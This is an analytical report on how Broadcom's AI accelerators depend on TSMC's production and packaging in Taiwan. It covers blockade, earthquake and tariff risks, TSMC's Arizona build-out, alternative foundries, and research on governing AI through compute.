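When Wei broke ground in Arizona, TSMC still made nearly all of its 3 nm and 2 nm wafers in Taiwan and did its CoWoS packaging there too. Broadcom's main AI chips use these processes, so Taiwan's share of their production is probably close to 100%. Broadcom's filings give TSMC's share of its outsourced wafers but do not break it down by country.

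### Blockade or war

A blockade of Taiwan would stop chip shipments at once, though rationing might keep some production lines running a little longer. Taiwan imports nearly all its fuel. In 2025, gas-fired plants generated almost half its electricity, and gas importers had to keep only about 11 days' supply. TSMC also needs imported chemicals, spare parts, and HBM for Broadcom's packages.

Broadcom keeps most of its product inventory in Malaysia, where a blockade of Taiwan would not trap it. But the company's total inventory would last only six to seven weeks, and much of it is probably unfinished. At the rate Broadcom forecast for the quarter to 1 November, each week without deliveries would hold back about $1.7 billion of AI revenue.

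Recovery would also be slow. A 3 nm wafer typically spends three to four months in the factory, and packaging takes about two more. If TSMC lost all its unfinished wafers, Broadcom would wait around half a year for new accelerators even if the buildings and equipment were intact. Rebuilding a damaged factory would take years.

In its filings, Broadcom mentions China-Taiwan relations only in a long list of political risks and does not estimate the possible loss. It warns that a military conflict could limit its supply until it found a replacement facility, and that its insurance might not cover the losses. No replacement with the necessary capacity exists for 3 nm accelerators in CoWoS packages.

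Bloomberg Economics estimated in January 2024 that a Chinese invasion of Taiwan that drew the United States into a local conflict would cost the world about $10 trillion, or 10% of its annual output. A blockade that cut Taiwan off from trade with the rest of the world, without a war, would cost about 5% in the first year. Both estimates combine the loss of chips with disrupted shipping, sanctions, tariffs and falling financial markets, so they are of little use for judging the effect of losing chips alone, and they don't measure the effect on Broadcom. They also predate most of the boom in AI spending, so the part due to chips may now be larger.

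### Earthquakes and power failures

Chip factories are sensitive to shaking because their machines align wafers to within a few nanometres, and a jolt can break or contaminate the wafers being processed. On 21 January 2025, a magnitude 6.4 earthquake struck Chiayi County in southern Taiwan, near TSMC's large factories in Tainan. TSMC found no structural damage but had to scrap wafers. Press reports estimated that tens of thousands were affected. TSMC put its loss after insurance at NT$5.3 billion (roughly $160 million). It kept its revenue forecast for the quarter at $25.0 billion to $25.8 billion, but now expected revenue to be at the lower end.

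An earthquake like this delays some orders by weeks or months but does not cut off supply. A stronger one could do more harm, especially if it damaged the electricity grid. The magnitude 7.6 earthquake of 1999 left the chip factories in Hsinchu without normal power for several days. Local accidents can also interrupt production. In April 2021, construction workers cut a cable to a TSMC factory in Tainan, and the factory lost grid power for several hours.

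Broadcom says in its filings that many of its sites and those of its manufacturers and suppliers are in California and around the Pacific Rim, where earthquakes are more common than average, and that one disaster could hit several suppliers at once. It also says that such events have not had a material effect on it so far, and it repeated this in its annual report for fiscal 2025, which covered the period of the January earthquake.

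TSMC is adding packaging capacity in the county where that earthquake struck. The Next Web's *TSMC breaks ground on more advanced packaging fabs in Chiayi* describes plans for three more plants at a site where two are already in mass production. *TSMC Expands Advanced Packaging Capacity in Southern Taiwan* (Qin and Yang, 2026) reports that the expansion is turning Taibao, a town of around 40,000 people, into one of the world's largest packaging bases. The new plants should ease the CoWoS shortage, but they will also increase the share of the world's packaging capacity that a single earthquake could disrupt.

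### Tariffs and other trade measures

A tariff would make chips more expensive without stopping production. The accelerator in the earlier example sells for $100 and costs $35 to make. If Broadcom absorbed a 25% duty on the full price, its gross profit would fall from $65 to $40, but the customer might pay some or all of the duty.

The United States introduced a 25% tariff on some advanced AI chips in January 2026, but exempted chips for US data centres, where Broadcom's customers install much of what they buy. As announced, a trade deal with Taiwan the same month let Taiwanese companies building US chip factories import up to 2.5 times the planned capacity free of the chip tariffs during construction. TSMC's spending in Arizona therefore also protects its exports from Taiwan against these tariffs.

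Broadcom says tariffs have not had a material effect on its results but could raise its costs considerably. Export restrictions could do more harm because they can stop deliveries. The company reports that trade tensions, particularly with China, have at times affected its supply of materials, including rare earth metals and gallium arsenide.

### What TSMC is building in Arizona

TSMC's Arizona plan has grown from $12 billion in 2020 to $265 billion. The company added $100 billion to an existing $65 billion commitment in March 2025 and announced another $100 billion in July 2026, according to the Department of Commerce's *Trump Administration Secures an Additional $100 Billion U.S. Semiconductor Manufacturing Investment* (2026). President Trump put the total at $365 billion at the December groundbreaking, but TSMC then confirmed that it was still $265 billion, according to Reuters' *TSMC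 says it has not increased investment in Arizona factory* (2026).

The $265 billion is planned spending, and much of it is for factories with no public opening date. The Arizona Commerce Authority's *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026) lists ten wafer factories, two packaging plants and a research centre. TSMC describes six of the wafer factories, both packaging plants and the research centre as current plans. It says only that it intends to build the other four wafer factories and more packaging plants.

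The production dates below come from GeekRadar's *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (2026), and the equipment dates come from Chen's *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (2026). A16 is a TSMC process that follows its first 2 nm generation.

| Arizona site | Process | Progress | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First wafer factory | 4 nm | In operation | Since late 2024 |
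| Second | 3 nm | Building complete; equipment due from the fourth quarter of 2026 | Second half of 2027 |
| Third | 2 nm and A16 | Equipment due from September 2027 | By the end of the decade |
| Fourth | Not specified | Early construction | No date |
| Fifth | Not specified | Groundbreaking on 4 December 2026 | No date |
| First packaging plant | Advanced packaging | Early construction | Opening planned by 2029 |

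TSMC confirmed in April that work had started on the fourth factory and the first packaging plant, according to the Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix* (2026). The 2029 date comes from *TSMC Unveils New A13 Process Node and CoWoS Roadmap* (Brown, 2026). TSMC also plans to bring A14, the generation after A16, to Arizona, but has not said when.

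Broadcom's main AI chips are almost certainly not made in Arizona. OpenAI's Jalapeño, Google's seventh-generation TPU and the Tomahawk 6 networking chip all use 3 nm, which the site will not produce in volume until the second half of 2027. The 4 nm factory there could make older Broadcom chips, but Broadcom does not appear to have announced any. Apple, by contrast, expects more than 100 million chips from Arizona in 2026, and AMD has validated server processors there. EconoTimes' *Broadcom Needs More TSMC Wafer Supply as AI Demand Exceeds Chip Capacity* (2026) lists Broadcom among the customers whose demand is driving the expansion, which may mean Broadcom wants capacity there later.

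AI chips made in Arizona still depend on packaging in Asia. TSMC has no packaging plant operating there, so wafers that need CoWoS generally have to go to Taiwan. If Broadcom moved a 3 nm accelerator to Arizona in late 2027, its wafers would probably need to be shipped to Taiwan too. During a blockade of Taiwan, the Arizona factory could keep producing wafers, but Broadcom would have few places to send them for packaging.

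Even when the announced factories are complete, Arizona will have only around 30% of TSMC's capacity at 2 nm and more advanced nodes, according to the City of Phoenix's *TSMC announces additional $100 billion investment in Arizona*. That would be enough to supply some customers during a disruption in Taiwan. Broadcom's share would depend on how TSMC, and perhaps the US government, divided the output.

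### Other packagers and foundries

Amkor, an American packaging company, has the clearest plan to package AI chips near TSMC's Arizona factories. It is building a campus in Peoria, near Phoenix, and aims to start production in early 2028. In October 2024, TSMC and Amkor signed a memorandum of understanding under which TSMC would buy packaging services there, including CoWoS. The memorandum is a weaker commitment than an order for a fixed quantity, and it does not reserve any capacity for Broadcom. But the campus could allow chips to be both made and packaged in Arizona about a year before TSMC's own packaging plant does.

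AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), a summary of a Taiwanese news report, says the shortage is sending packaging work that TSMC cannot handle to Amkor and to UMC, a Taiwanese foundry. This eases the shortage but may do little to reduce the concentration in Taiwan. Advanced Semiconductor Engineering (ASE) and Siliconware, part of the same group, also assemble chips for Broadcom, and both have their main operations in Taiwan.

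Intel's alternative to the large silicon interposer is its embedded multi-die interconnect bridge (EMIB), which uses small pieces of silicon set into the substrate to connect neighbouring dies only where their edges meet. A newer version, EMIB-T, adds vertical connections through the bridges to carry power and signals. AsiaAI.FYI says Intel is promoting EMIB-T for custom chips from Google and Amazon, but reports no signed order. If Google chose EMIB-T for a TPU that Broadcom develops, TSMC could still make the dies, but Broadcom would have to redesign the package.

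Replacing TSMC as the maker of the dies is harder, and Broadcom has come closest with Intel. Cherney reported in September 2024 that Broadcom's engineers had tested Intel's 18A process and found it not yet ready for high-volume production. Broadcom said then that it had not finished its evaluation. In March 2025, Reuters reported that Broadcom and Nvidia were running further tests. Broadcom does not appear to have announced a product made with 18A.

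In July 2025, Samsung signed a contract worth about $16.5 billion to make AI chips for Tesla, which plans to use Samsung's new factory in Texas. The deal shows that a big customer will commit to a leading-edge foundry other than TSMC, but it is not evidence that Samsung could match TSMC's yields on a Broadcom accelerator, whose much larger dies are more likely to contain defects.

TSMC's lead limits how much Samsung and Intel could help in an emergency. TSMC had 75% of the world foundry market in the third quarter of 2026, according to yam News' *科技巨頭爭搶晶圓產能* (2026), and its share of the most advanced processes is higher. If its Taiwanese factories stopped, all its customers would turn to Samsung and Intel at once. Only customers that had already adapted their designs to Samsung's or Intel's processes could use the available capacity quickly.

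### Google's second designer

Using MediaTek, a Taiwanese company, for one of its TPUs gives Google more bargaining power over Broadcom's prices and some protection if Broadcom makes a design mistake or runs short of engineers. But MediaTek also relies on TSMC for its advanced chips.

Suppose, for illustration, that each designer has a 10% chance of a serious delay in a given year and TSMC has a 2% chance of a long stoppage. If these events are independent, a customer with one designer has about a 12% chance of getting no new chips on time. With two designers, the chance falls to about 3%, because either both designers would have to be late or TSMC would have to stop. TSMC accounts for two of those three percentage points, and adding more designers would not reduce them.

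MediaTek might help Google more in an ordinary shortage. It already buys 3 nm wafers for phone chips, and might be able to use some of them for TPUs if phone sales were weak. That would increase Google's supply without increasing TSMC's total output. For Broadcom, the arrangement means more competition without changing its reliance on TSMC.

### Memory from South Korea

Moving die production and packaging out of Taiwan would still leave Broadcom dependent on South Korea, where SK Hynix and Samsung make most of their HBM. A long stoppage in either place could delay finished accelerators. Micron reduces the dependence on South Korea somewhat, but it makes much of its HBM in Taiwan and Japan. SK Hynix plans to begin production at an HBM packaging plant in Indiana in 2028, though the plant would still need memory dies from elsewhere.

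### What AI governance researchers draw from the concentration

The same concentration could make AI easier to regulate, as Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim, Haydn Belfield and colleagues argue in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Large AI systems need many specialised chips, which governments can count and keep from particular buyers. Data and algorithms are harder to control because people can copy them. Since only a few companies can make the chips, a government could track most of the supply with information from those companies. The paper proposes measures such as an international chip registry, and warns that badly designed controls could invade privacy or concentrate power.

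Epoch AI's estimates give some support to the claim that the chips can be counted. Epoch was able to work out from public information roughly how many CoWoS wafers went into Google's TPUs, and TSMC's own records would be far more exact. Custom accelerators may be especially easy to track because each design has one buyer, whereas Nvidia's chips often pass through resellers.

A factory's production count does not show where its chips end up. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025) estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of 140,000. The foundry may not know its real customer either. TSMC made dies for a Chinese designer, Sophgo, that turned up in Huawei's AI processors despite US export controls. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department responded with a rule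 requiring foundries and packaging companies to check more carefully whether advanced chips fell under the controls.

Better algorithms also weaken chip controls. Konstantin Pilz, Lennart Heim and Nicholas Brown argued in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) that as efficiency improves, more groups can reach a given level of capability with the hardware they have. The developers with the most chips would still tend to reach new capabilities first. Chip controls could therefore give governments time to prepare for a dangerous capability, but could not keep it rare indefinitely. Controls also give excluded countries a reason to build their own factories, as China is doing. Those factories would eventually reduce the concentration that makes the controls work.

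Other researchers worry more about a disruption. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argued that the United States should make AI chips at home because a conflict over Taiwan could cut off its supply. Moving production need not make the chips much harder to count, because TSMC would run the new factories in Arizona as well as those in Taiwan and would still hold most of the production records. Larger orders for Samsung and Intel would add two companies, both of which already report to regulators in the United States or an allied country.
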